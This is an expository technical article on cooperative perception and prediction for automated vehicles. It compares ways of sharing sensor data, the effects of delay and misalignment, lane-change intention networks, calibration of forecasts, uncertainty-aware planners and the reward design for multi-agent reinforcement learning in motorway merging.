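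The server merges the poles' lists because several poles may report the same car. Waiting for every list would let one slow message delay the rest, so the server waits only for roughly the slowest pole's average delay plus two standard deviations. If a pole's list has not arrived by then, the server fills the gap with a prediction from that pole's last track. When Ning and colleagues replayed recorded 5G delays, this method cut the 99th-percentile wait from 75.7 to 57.0 ms without losing any objects.

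When the merged list reaches the automated car, the car's software corrects for the delay and matches the listed objects to its own tracks. *CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a remote detection less weight if it is old, uncertain or from a less trusted source. Its planner treats a remote object like any other, predicting the object's path, finding the conflict and slowing the car before the crossing point.

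### Raw data, network features or object lists

A sender can share its sensor data at three stages of processing. Raw data consists of lidar points or camera images, which the receiver combines with its own before running its detector. Intermediate features are the values computed partway through the sender's neural network, usually arranged as a grid seen from above. An object list contains finished detections, each with a position, size, heading and type, and often a speed.

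In *V2V4Real*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023) compared all three on real roads. They drove a Tesla and a Ford, each with a 32-beam lidar, within 150 m of each other around Columbus, Ohio. They scored the detection of other vehicles by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real vehicles with fewer false detections. In the results below, a detection counts as correct if its box and the true box share at least half the space they cover together.

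| Shared by the second car | Kilobytes per frame | Score with no transmission delay | Score with data 100 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Object list | 3 | 55.0 | 50.2 |
| Features (best of five networks) | 200 | 66.5 | 58.6 |
| Raw lidar points | 960 | 59.7 | 52.1 |

At ten frames a second, sending these amounts takes about 0.24 megabits per second for object lists, 16 for features and 77 for raw points. The LTE-generation radios that Wu and colleagues tested carried about 1.6 megabits per second, which would have been enough only for the object lists. The features would have exceeded that limit even after the 32-fold compression that Xu and colleagues applied.

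Sharing helped most at long range. Between 50 and 100 m away, the score rose from 4.8 for one car alone to 36.2 with object lists. Within 30 m, under a stricter rule requiring 70 per cent overlap, object lists lowered the score from 42.6 to 36.8. The merging step probably sometimes kept the other car's slightly misplaced box instead of the receiver's own. A car should therefore rely on its own sensors for nearby objects that it can see clearly.

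Roadside sensors bring a similar gain. *DAIR-V2X* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) paired a car carrying a 40-beam lidar with 300-beam roadside lidars at 28 junctions in Beijing. The car alone scored 31.3. Adding the list of objects detected from the roadside raised the score to 41.9 and required only 336 bytes per frame. Adding the raw roadside lidar points instead raised it to 50.0 but required about 4,100 times as much data.

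Object lists score lower than raw data because they contain only what each sender's detector found. If two lidars each get a few points on a pedestrian, both detectors may miss the person, and the merged list will then omit them too. A detector that receives all the points together is more likely to find the person. At the Waterloo roundabout, merging object lists from eight poles' lidars gave a score of 80.7 for cars and trucks but only 12.8 for pedestrians and cyclists. Pooling the raw lidar points raised those scores to 97.7 and 61.5. Adding cameras raised the object-list score for pedestrians and cyclists only to 34.4. Ning and colleagues split their recordings at random, moment by moment, so the training and test data contain nearly identical scenes. The scores are probably too high for a new site, although the gap between the methods is large enough to take seriously.

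Bad weather makes detection harder, but the dataset from Xu and colleagues and V2X-Real, another large dataset that combines vehicles and roadside units, contain only clear-weather recordings. At Waterloo, detection of pedestrians and cyclists from pooled lidar and camera data scored 58.5 in heavy snow, compared with 65.4 in sunshine. In freezing rain, ice on the sensors blocked some lidar beams completely.

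Object lists are also the easiest to exchange between manufacturers. A position and a speed mean the same thing whichever sensor or neural network produced them, as Qu and colleagues point out. A network can use features only if it was trained to read them, so two carmakers would have to agree on a network and coordinate their updates. Sharing raw data removes the need for a common network, but the receiver's detector must work with data from unfamiliar lidars and cameras, and the link must have enough bandwidth to carry it.

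Cropped lidar clouds are a useful middle option for roadside units. Over commercial 5G, clouds of 30 to 40 kilobytes reached the Waterloo server in 44 ms on average, with no losses. Pairs of compressed camera images took 2.2 s, and 64 per cent never arrived. Ning and colleagues suggest sending object lists by default and richer data from places such as pedestrian crossings. Their detection results support that choice, since object lists lose the most on pedestrians.

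### Aligning time

A car crossing at 15 m/s moves 3 m if the report of its position takes 200 ms to arrive. Without correction, the receiving software places the car 3 m behind its true position and expects it at the crossing point 0.2 s later than it will arrive. For a car 4.5 m long, the reported and true boxes share 1.5 m of a combined 7.5 m, an overlap of 20 per cent. A benchmark that requires 50 per cent would count both a missed car and a false detection.

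Projecting the car forward at its last known speed should remove most of this error, as it does for late messages from connected cars. If the speed estimate is wrong by 1 m/s, an error of 20 cm remains after 200 ms, and braking at 6 m/s² adds 12 cm.

The correction has recovered less on real data than in this calculation. At the Beijing junctions, the object-list score fell from 41.9 to 40.2 when roadside data were one frame (100 ms) late, and to 35.3 when they were two frames late. Correcting for motion raised these scores to 40.8 and 36.7, recovering only about a fifth of the loss at 200 ms. Yu and colleagues estimated each speed from two consecutive frames. If a detected position jitters by 10 cm between frames, the speed is wrong by 1 m/s, so a longer track should give a better correction. Even without correction, the late reports gave a higher score than the car's own sensors, which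 scored 31.3.

Late features are harder to correct because they don't include a speed for each object. In *Fresh, Not Full*, Yang, Xu and Yang (2026) replayed Wu and colleagues' recordings. The smallest feature messages from three partners took 893 ms to arrive, so the receiver combined its current view with a scene about eight frames old. In one case, a car moved 5.6 m in 0.8 s, and the software missed it at its true position and reported a "ghost" at its old one. Over the whole test set, with 70 per cent overlap required, the delay cut the score from 23.8 to 17.0. In a separate set of recordings, the first 100 ms of delay caused more than half of the loss.

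Yang and colleagues kept the delayed messages but added a small, prompt update containing only the grid cells that had changed most from the receiver's stored version. This recovered about 80 per cent of the loss with 6 per cent of the data. Choosing cells by the detector's confidence recovered less than 5 per cent, because a stopped car may be easy to detect but already be correct in the stored version. To identify the changes, the sender keeps an exact copy of the receiver's grid. This worked in a replay with modelled delays, where the sender had the arrival time of every message. Over a real radio, the receiver would also have to confirm what it had received.

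All these methods need synchronised clocks. If the roadside clock is 50 ms off, the crossing car appears 0.75 m from its true position, and the receiver cannot detect the error from the time stamp. Wu and colleagues set every clock from satellite signals. Ning and colleagues synchronised their poles over the network and triggered all the sensors together, which kept most measurements within 5 ms of the intended moment. When the sensors ran on their own schedules, deviations reached about 40 ms.

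### Aligning position

When the receiver converts a report to its own coordinates, any error in either vehicle's position or heading shifts the object's calculated position. The shift from a heading error grows with distance. If the sending car's heading is wrong by 1°, an object 50 m from that car appears 0.9 m to the side of its true position. When the sender is a roadside unit, engineers can survey its position during installation, which leaves the receiving car as the main source of error. Heavy vehicles, wind or repairs may shift the unit's mounting, so it still needs periodic checks.

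Satellite positioning alone may be too inaccurate for this. Qu and colleagues added noise to the vehicle positions in recorded driving data, then corrected them by matching kerbs, walls and road edges in the lidar scan to a stored map. With the mildest noise, the correction reduced the average position error from 2.26 to 0.52 m and the heading error from 4.47° to 0.74°. For an object 50 m away, the smaller heading error would reduce the sideways shift from 3.9 to 0.65 m. With the harshest noise, the average position error was still 2.12 m after correction, enough to put a reported car in the wrong lane.

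### Whether the car responds in time

Detection scores do not measure whether the receiving car brakes in time or whether there are fewer crashes. They also give a parked car the same weight as one about to cross the receiving car's path.

Ning and colleagues came closer to the driving task by measuring how often every relevant road user around an automated shuttle was visible. They counted a vehicle as visible if the pooled raw data had at least 30 lidar points on it, and a pedestrian or cyclist if there were at least 10. When the shuttle was in the roundabout and other vehicles were about to enter, all of them were visible to its own lidar 46 per cent of the time. Adding the roadside lidars raised this to 100 per cent. For pedestrians and cyclists waiting to cross, the figure rose from 33 to 86 per cent. The roadside lidars could add much less as the shuttle approached the roundabout, because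 its own lidar already gave a complete view at least 96 per cent of the time. The object lists that the system sends over 5G would probably include fewer people than the pooled raw data, and the study's measure did not take the shuttle's driving decisions into account.

Qu and colleagues did test the response, using two Toyota Siennas at junctions with blocked views. One car sent its object list and position directly to the other, using 0.09 megabits per second. The average delay from sensing to planning was 89 ms. Across the test scenarios, sharing changed the receiving car's results as follows:

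| Measure | Own sensors only | With shared object list |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | 2.05 s | 6.62 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 0.31 m/s² | 0.06 m/s² |
| Distance to the conflict zone | 2.01 m | 4.12 m |
| Planning steps that broke a safety rule | 18% | 2% |

In one left turn, the car's own sensors detected an approaching vehicle only when it entered the conflict zone. With the shared list of detections, the car planned an early stop. This is good evidence that a shared detection can change what a real automated car does. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Qu and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor the spread of the results. Even without sharing, the braking needed was very gentle, so the overall figures provide little evidence about emergencies.

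Some hazards appear too late for a car to stop, even with roadside help. *CoSel*, a 2026 simulation study, tested a cooperative driving system of the same name, which collided in 17 of 72 staged scenarios beside a roadside unit. Eleven of the collisions involved a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. In nine of those, the pedestrian entered the car's lane about one second after becoming visible, too soon for the car to stop. A faster link would not have helped much, because the car would have had to approach the obstacle more slowly before anyone appeared.

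A warning to a human driver also has to allow for reaction time. In the crossroads example, a one-second reaction would use 12 m of the 48 m available and raise the braking needed from 1.6 to 2.2 m/s². That braking is still moderate, but the calculation assumes that the driver notices and believes the warning. Repeated false alarms, from ghosts or deliberately false detections, could teach drivers to ignore the system. A field trial should therefore record when drivers brake, how often they receive false warnings, and how many conflicts occur with the warnings on and off. Showing that the warnings reduce crashes would take a much longer trial at many more junctions.

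## Predicting what human drivers will do

An automated car can make room gently for a driver who is about to cut in only if its software predicts the move. Slowing at 1 m/s² for three seconds takes 3 m/s off the car's speed and opens 4.5 m of extra gap, while slowing for one second opens only half a metre. *Deep Learning-Based Traffic Safety Solution*, the 2021 study that gave this subject its name, presents a system for predicting such moves. The system uses driving records to estimate the probability that a driver intends to change to the left lane, keep the lane or change to the right lane.

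### From driving records to a probability

The study uses a driving trajectory dataset and a naturalistic-driving dataset. Trajectory data give each vehicle's position over time. Naturalistic data come from people driving in ordinary traffic, often in cars fitted with instruments. *IAMCV Multi-Scenario Vehicle Interaction Dataset* (Certad, del Re and colleagues, 2024) sorts driving datasets by whether the sensors are at fixed points beside the road (as in the American NGSIM dataset), on drones (as in highD, which covers German motorways) or on a test car. The IAMCV test car logged its steering angle, pedal positions and wheel speeds as well as lidar and camera data. Such signals may show that a driver is preparing to move before the car has drifted, but most human-driven cars don't transmit them to others.

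Each dataset goes into its own long short-term memory (LSTM) network, according to Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions*. An LSTM works through a sequence one time step at a time and carries a memory, called the state, from each step to the next. At every step it computes four quantities from the new measurements and its own previous output. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old state to keep, the candidate *c* is new information, the input gate *i* sets how much of that to add, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the result to pass on. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, give the update as

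$$s_t = f_t\, s_{t-1} + i_t\, c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(s_t)$$

where *s* is the state and *h* the output. Suppose one element of the state stands at 0.60, and the network computes *f* = 0.9, *i* = 0.5, *c* = 0.4 and *o* = 0.8. The new state is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.74, and the output is 0.8 × tanh(0.74) = 0.50. A slow drift towards the lane line can build up in the state over two seconds, even if the sideways movement in any single step is smaller than the measurement noise.

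After the last time step, a final layer turns the output into one score *z* for each intention. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the scores for moving left, keeping lane and moving right, then divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2.64, 1.61 and 0 become 14.0, 5.0 and 1.0, which gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. These are always positive and add up to 1, but drivers given a 0.70 chance of moving left may not do so seven times in ten.

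The last operation combines the two networks. Huang and colleagues write the rule for *k* networks, where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that network *i* gives to intention *j*:

$$m_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{ij}, \qquad p_j^{\text{fused}} = \frac{m_j}{\sum_l m_l}$$

With two networks, this is a plain average. If one gives (left 0.70, keep 0.25, right 0.05) and the other gives (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), the result is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05). The division changes nothing here because the averages already add up to 1. The second network alone would have predicted that the driver stays in lane, but the average favours a move to the left. Equal weights suit two networks that are about equally reliable and make different mistakes. If one is much worse, or if both fail on the same drivers, averaging helps little.

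The combined system reached recognition rates of 91.58 per cent for left lane changes and 90.88 per cent for right ones. The study's abstract omits the datasets and the prediction horizon (how far ahead the system forecasts). Without the horizon, the rates are hard to compare with later results, because a lane change is much easier to recognise half a second before the car crosses the line than five seconds before. The abstract also reports no controller that acts on the forecasts and no crash outcomes.

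It places the networks in a 5G-enabled transport system but doesn't compare results with and without 5G, so the recognition rates are not evidence that the radio link helps. In principle, 5G could help by delivering tracks of hidden cars from roadside sensors, or steering and indicator signals from connected human-driven cars. Its low latency matters little here, since the 17 ms round trip that Rico measured is about half a per cent of a three-second prediction horizon.

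### Why half the alarms can be wrong

The share of lane-change alarms that are correct depends on how often drivers change lanes and how often the system raises an alarm for drivers who stay in their lane. A recognition rate of 91 per cent therefore does not by itself mean that nine alarms in ten are right.

Suppose that 5 per cent of time windows precede a lane change, that the system catches 91 per cent of these, and that it also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the other windows. In 1,000 windows:

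| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change follows | 45.5 | 4.5 | 50 |
| No lane change follows | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

About 49 per cent of the alarms (45.5 of 93) are correct. Engineers call this share the precision and the 91 per cent the recall. Because lane-keeping windows outnumber lane-change windows by 19 to 1, a small error rate among them produces about as many false alarms as there are correct ones.

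The assumed 5 per cent is realistic, though possibly high. For a simulation study, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, used an hour of traffic from the highD drone recordings, in which 15.8 per cent of 2,325 vehicles changed lanes. The recordings covered about 420 m of road, which a car at 30 m/s crosses in 14 s. If each vehicle that changed lanes did so once, the three seconds before a lane change made up roughly 0.158 × 3 / 14 = 3.4 per cent of driving time.

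Successive windows overlap, so 47.5 false alarms represent fewer than 47.5 separate incidents. Some of these alarms also detect real attempts to change lanes. A driver may start a lane change and abandon it when the gap closes, and a dataset then records lane-keeping. Huang and colleagues note that research has mostly neglected these failed attempts. Detecting them would help a planner, since the driver may try again.

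Raising the alarm threshold cuts false alarms but causes the system to miss more lane changes. De Cristofaro and colleagues argue that where safety matters most, a system should predict further ahead and accept more false alarms, because an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre does not necessarily reduce safety. That is reasonable if the system responds by easing off the accelerator, but if it brakes hard, a false alarm creates a rear-end conflict with the car behind.

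### Transformers and longer horizons

De Cristofaro and colleagues compared three types of network on highD, which contains 147 hours of driving and more than 110,000 vehicle trajectories from 2017 and 2018. Each network used the positions and speeds of the target vehicle and up to eight neighbours to predict whether the target would change lanes within a set time. For every lane change, the team picked a random moment within that time, so the test included both imminent and more distant manoeuvres. They used about as many lane-keeping samples as lane changes. The table gives the share of samples that the best version of each network classified correctly from two seconds of observation.

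| Lane change within | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 94.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 89.6% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 81.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 78.5% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

A convolutional network slides small filters along the recording to pick out short patterns of motion. A transformer compares all the time steps with one another, using an operation called attention. For each time step it computes three sets of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then measures how well that step's query matches every key, converts the matches into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions:

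$$\text{attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. Match scores of 2, 1 and 0, after division by √*d*, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small swerve two seconds ago can therefore affect the forecast directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry it through every step in between. Huang and colleagues say that early information fades in LSTMs, which they consider a weakness, and cite a study in which a transformer also cut computing time by 42 per cent. They still consider improved LSTMs a good choice for short recordings.

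Attention can also link vehicles. A slow lorry ahead of the target gives its driver a reason to move out, and a car alongside gives the driver a reason to wait. The use of neighbours predates the 2021 design. *Learning Vehicle Cooperative Lane-changing Behavior from Observed Trajectories in the NGSIM Dataset* (2018) fed neighbouring vehicles' current states into an LSTM and reported higher accuracy. Later networks learn which neighbours matter at each moment. Gao, Wei and colleagues compared networks in *Lane-changing intention prediction based on spatiotemporal feature and interaction modeling*. With two seconds of input, a transformer classified 97.3 per cent of samples correctly, against 93.5 per cent for an LSTM that included neighbours. Modelling interactions does not guarantee a good forecast, as one network that represented vehicles as a graph reached 95.9 per cent and another only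 80.5 per cent.

The prediction horizon affected the results more than the choice of network. In the highD tests, extending the horizon from three seconds to six lowered the transformer's score by 13 percentage points, while replacing the LSTM with the transformer raised the score by 2 to 7 points. The transformer began to miss lane changes once they were two to three seconds away, and training it on longer horizons did not extend that range. Some of this may be due to the drivers rather than the networks, because a driver who has not yet decided to change lanes gives few clues.

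Even the three-second figure overstates how much useful warning the network gives. Highway datasets usually time a lane change from the moment the vehicle's centre crosses the line, and De Cristofaro and colleagues did the same. A car 1.8 m wide touches the line when its centre is still 0.9 m away. At a sideways speed of 0.6 m/s, that happens 1.5 s before the centre crosses. The car is therefore already entering the next lane for the last half of a three-second horizon, and the network is recognising a manoeuvre that a simple rule about lane position would also detect.

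The balanced test also understates the false-alarm problem. At the three-second horizon, the transformer identified 1,647 of 1,714 lane changes and raised false alarms in 44 of 1,651 lane-keeping samples, so 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. If only 5 per cent of samples preceded a lane change, 65 per cent of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. At six seconds, it identified 84 per cent of lane changes and raised false alarms in 15 per cent of lane-keeping samples. If the share of samples preceding a lane change doubled to 10 per cent because of the longer window, 39 per cent of alarms would be correct.

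### Calibrated probabilities and several possible paths

An alarm discards most of the information in the forecast. A planner can do more with the probability itself, provided it is calibrated. When a calibrated system gives a 30 per cent chance of a lane change, one follows about 30 per cent of the time.

Suppose easing off for a driver who stays in lane has cost *C*ᶠ, and failing to ease off for a driver who cuts in has cost *C*ᵐ. Easing off is worthwhile when the probability of a cut-in exceeds

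$$p^{*} = \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

where the subscripts stand for false alarm and miss. If a miss is ten times as costly, the threshold is 1/11, or 9 per cent. The car should respond to quite unlikely cut-ins, but the rule fails if the network's 9 per cent really means 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

Training on balanced data, which helps a network learn from rare lane changes, distorts exactly these numbers. The network learns in a world where half of all samples precede a lane change. If real traffic differs only in how common lane changes are, a correction multiplies the odds:

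$$\frac{p_{\text{road}}}{1-p_{\text{road}}} = \frac{p_{\text{balanced}}}{1-p_{\text{balanced}}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where π is the true share of samples that precede a lane change. With π at 5 per cent, an output of 0.70 becomes 0.11 and an output of 0.50 becomes 0.05. Under the ten-to-one costs above, the car should ease off in the former case and hold its speed in the latter. Without the correction it would ease off in both.

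Long training on limited data can also make a network overconfident. Temperature scaling is a common remedy. Engineers divide every score by a constant *T* before the softmax and choose *T* using recordings that the network did not train on. With *T* = 2, the earlier scores of 2.64, 1.61 and 0 give probabilities of 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14 instead of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The order stays the same, so the accuracy doesn't change, but the forecast is less certain. A single constant cannot fix a network that is overconfident at ramps and underconfident elsewhere, so engineers need to check calibration separately for each kind of road and manoeuvre.

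Trajectory prediction estimates the path a driver will take, so it covers not just whether the driver will probably move left but when, how fast and into which part of the gap. A network trained to minimise squared error that outputs a single path tends towards the average of the possible paths, which may be one no driver would take. If a driver has a 70 per cent chance of staying in lane and a 30 per cent chance of moving 3.5 m to the left, the average path is 1.05 m to the left, close to the lane line. Newer predictors therefore output several paths, each with a probability.

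Researchers often score a predictor that outputs several possible paths only by the error of its best path, the one closest to what the driver did. The predictor can therefore score well by including the right path somewhere in its list, even if it assigns that path a poor probability. A planner that receives six paths with poor probabilities may brake for the wrong one, so the predictor should also pass a calibration check.

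### Passing uncertainty to the planner

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, built a planner that becomes more cautious when it is unclear what nearby drivers will do. Their system, UAMP, gives each human-driven vehicle a probability for five actions: holding speed, accelerating, slowing, and changing lane to either side. It measures the uncertainty of that forecast by its entropy,

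$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. UAMP then averages the entropies of the surrounding vehicles, giving nearby ones more weight. The result, ε, sets how far the true probabilities might lie from the forecast. During training by reinforcement learning, the planner values each action by the worst case within that distance.

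Suppose a planner scores holding speed at +10 if the neighbouring driver stays in lane and −100 if the driver cuts in, and scores easing off at +4 either way. With a 5 per cent chance of a cut-in, holding speed has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, slightly more than easing off. If the forecast could be wrong by 10 percentage points, the chance could be as high as 15 per cent. The expected score for holding speed would then be −6.5, so a planner that acts on the worst case eases off.

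Cheng and colleagues tested UAMP in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on roads with two, three and four lanes. Of the simulated drivers, 20 per cent were aggressive, 60 per cent normal and 20 per cent cautious. The table shows the share of runs that the automated vehicles completed without a collision.

| Method | Use of forecasts | 2 lanes | 3 lanes | 4 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAMP | With uncertainty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
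| P-DRL | Taken as certain | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| MAPPO-PIS | Taken as certain | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| IPPO | None | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| MVCM (fixed rules) | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A wrong forecast can be worse than none if the planner treats it as certain. On two lanes, the learned controller with no forecasts did better than both controllers that treated forecasts as certain. These methods also differ in other ways, so a comparison within UAMP is more informative. When Cheng and colleagues kept UAMP's forecasts but removed the allowance for uncertainty, the vehicles still drove faster than they did without forecasts, but fewer arrived safely and the ride became rougher.

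The fixed-rule controller also avoided every collision, but UAMP gave a smoother ride with shorter or equal travel times. Its vehicles averaged 15.2 m/s on two lanes, compared with 13.2 m/s under the fixed-rule controller, and speeds were nearly equal on four lanes. In traffic with mostly aggressive drivers, however, UAMP's vehicles took longer to arrive than those of the fixed-rule controller, though they accelerated and braked much more gently.

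A weakness of UAMP is that it measures uncertainty by entropy, which describes how spread out a forecast is, not how often it is wrong. If the predictor gives a 99 per cent chance that a driver will hold speed, entropy is close to zero and the planner makes almost no allowance for error, even if such forecasts fail one time in ten. Five equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.61, but two probability distributions can be at most 1 apart on UAMP's distance scale, so when entropy is above 1 the planner prepares for the worst possible behaviour. Setting ε from the predictor's measured errors on new recordings would make the planner's caution depend on how reliable the forecasts are.

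KDDRL, a system from Fang and colleagues, starts from a standard car-following formula and uses a generative network to turn the formula's output into a more realistic two-second path for the vehicle ahead in each lane. The automated car's controller receives the predicted distance to each of these vehicles after one and two seconds. It also receives the probabilities that a human driver in the car's place would move left, stay in lane or move right. The network's random input lets it generate different paths for the same situation, but the controller gets only two distances per vehicle, with no measure of their spread.

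In simulated traffic based on highD, KDDRL had a collision rate of 0.1 per cent, against 0.7 to 2.7 per cent for four other learned controllers. When a vehicle 100 to 300 m ahead braked to a standstill for three seconds, the rate was 1.0 per cent, compared with 24.8 and 24.1 per cent for two of the others. Without the predicted paths or lane-change probabilities, 3.4 per cent of KDDRL's runs ended in a collision. Adding the probabilities reduced this to 2.6 per cent, and adding the paths as well reduced it to 0.1 per cent.

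That is a large effect from a two-second forecast. However, the simulated human drivers followed the same type of car-following formula that the predictor builds on, so they were probably easier to predict than real drivers. A controller using only fixed rules had no collisions, though it was the slowest of those compared. If each rate comes from 1,000 runs, as in the braking test, KDDRL's 0.1 per cent is a single collision, which is too few to tell whether it is less safe than the fixed rules.

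### How drivers respond to automated cars

Every forecast so far assumes that people will behave around automated cars as they do around human-driven ones. The highD recordings date from 2017 and 2018, when people drove practically every vehicle on those motorways, so a network trained on them has learned how drivers respond to other human drivers.

An automated car may change how people drive around it by driving differently itself. If it keeps a gap of 60 m at 30 m/s where many people would leave 36 m, other drivers have more room to cut in. A neural network can allow for this to some extent, provided its training data include enough long gaps. It cannot learn from those data how drivers behave once they recognise the car and expect it to give way. Drivers who find that it always brakes for a car nosing out of a side road may start nosing out sooner and more abruptly because they no longer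 wait to see whether it will yield.

Drivers may follow an automated car more closely if they find it smooth and predictable, or may leave a larger gap if it has braked in front of them for no visible reason. At 30 m/s, a driver who shortens the gap from 36 to 24 m has 0.4 s less to react if the automated car brakes on a false alarm.

Even modest changes in driver behaviour could make a network with a good recognition rate miss many more lane changes. Suppose that near automated cars, 10 per cent of time windows precede a lane change instead of 5 per cent, and that more abrupt moves reduce the share the network detects from 91 to 80 per cent. Missed lane changes would rise from 4.5 to 20 per 1,000 windows. The precision of the alarms would also increase, because real lane changes would be more common, so a team that monitored only precision would think the system had improved.

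In *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Hang and colleagues (2023) observe that automated vehicles tend to brake too defensively, which wastes time and may reduce people's trust in them. To test a better approach with realistic human drivers, they filmed a junction without traffic signals in Shanghai and kept 79 encounters with a post-encroachment time of less than three seconds. An algorithm grouped the drivers by speed and acceleration into conservative, normal and aggressive types, with average speeds of 1.3, 3.3 and 6.3 m/s. The team then estimated how strongly each type valued progress, staying on its path and avoiding a collision, and used these preferences to simulate human drivers encountering automated cars.

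Each of these simulated drivers chooses its action based on what the other vehicle might do. But their preferences come from encounters between people and stay fixed however often the automated car gives way. The simulated drivers in the UAMP and KDDRL tests also keep the same settings whether or not the vehicle ahead is automated. Speed is also a doubtful measure of aggression at a junction, since a driver may be going faster because the other has already yielded.

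Adaptation can also create a feedback loop. Suppose the software wrongly predicts a cut-in and slows the car. The gap widens, the neighbouring driver moves into it, and the log records a correct prediction. If engineers retrain the network on such logs, it may predict more cut-ins, so the car slows more often and causes still more of them. To compare its options, as in the earlier merge, the planner needs a separate forecast for each, such as a 10 per cent chance of a cut-in if the car holds its speed and 35 per cent if it slows. Ordinary recordings are a poor source for these figures because people often slow down after noticing an indicator or a drift towards the line. Slowing and cut-ins therefore occur together even when the wider gap made no difference.

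Researchers could make small changes to the automated car's gap at random times, on a test track or within safe limits on a road, to help separate cause from coincidence. To measure how drivers' behavior changes when they recognize the car as automated, engineers could drive the same car with the same software, sometimes with its roof sensors visible and sometimes with them disguised. Any difference in how closely people follow it or how often they cut in would come from what they believe about the car, because its driving would be the same. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison over months, as local drivers get used to the cars, and after any software update that changes how readily the cars give way.

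## Training vehicles to merge and drive together

An automated car must choose its own action even when it has a good forecast of what a human driver will do, and at a busy ramp several automated cars must choose at once. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains these cars together, so each car's reward also depends on what the others do. Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) applied it to motorway merging in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*. Unlike later planners such as UAMP, their early method does not allow for uncertain forecasts, but it is a useful example because they specify every part of it, from the cars' observations to the final safety check.

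### Observations, actions and shared learning

The simulated motorway is 520 m long, with one through lane and a 100 m merging lane starting at 320 m. Automated and human-driven cars start on both the motorway and the ramp, at 25 to 27 m/s. Light traffic has one to three cars of each kind and medium traffic two to four. Dense traffic has four to six automated cars and three to five human-driven ones. Roughly half the cars are therefore automated, a much higher share than on public roads.

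Each automated car observes the five nearest vehicles within 150 m along the road. For each one, it receives five numbers: whether a vehicle is present, and its relative position and speed both along and across the road. The simulator supplies these numbers directly, so tracking failures and late messages never affect the policy's input.

Every 0.2 s, the policy chooses one of five actions: move left, move right, hold speed, speed up or slow down. A conventional controller then works out the steering and throttle. The software gives impossible actions, such as moving left from the leftmost lane, a score of minus 100 million before the softmax step, which makes their probability practically zero.

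All the automated cars use the same neural network weights, which is called parameter sharing. They still act differently because each car feeds in its own observations. Data from cars on the ramp also improves the policy for cars on the motorway, and the number of cars can change without any redesign.

During training, the network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the total future reward *V* from the present situation *s*. After each step, the training procedure compares what happened with what the critic expected:

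$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the critic estimates the value of both the present and the new situation at 100, and the reward is 2.4. Then *A* = 2.4 + 99 − 100 = 1.4, and training makes the car's action more likely. If the new situation's estimated value is only 90, *A* is −8.5 and training makes the action less likely.

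Training took two million steps, or about 111 hours of simulated driving. For dense traffic, Chen and colleagues started from a policy already trained in easier traffic, which raised the average speed during training from 18 to 22 m/s.

### The four-part reward

At each step, an automated car's own reward is

$$r = 200\,r_c + r_s + 4\,r_h + 4\,r_m$$

The collision term *r*ᶜ is −1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The speed term *r*ₛ rises from 0 at 10 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. The other two terms cover headway and merging:

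$$r_h = \log\frac{d}{1.2\,v}, \qquad r_m = -\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-L)^2}{10L}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance to the vehicle ahead, *v* is the car's speed, *x* is how far it has travelled along the ramp and *L* is the ramp's length.

The headway term is zero when the car is 1.2 s behind the vehicle ahead, which is a 30 m gap at 25 m/s. At that speed, a 20 m gap gives log(20/30) = −0.41 and a 45 m gap gives log(45/30) = +0.41, which become −1.6 and +1.6 after multiplying by 4. The merging term discourages a car from waiting on the ramp. On a 100 m ramp, it subtracts 0.3 points per step at the halfway point and 4 at the end.

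A motorway car travelling at 25 m/s with a 45 m gap receives a reward of 0.75 for speed and 1.6 for headway, or about 2.4 per step. The penalty for a collision is 200, equal to the reward from 84 such steps, or 17 s of good driving.

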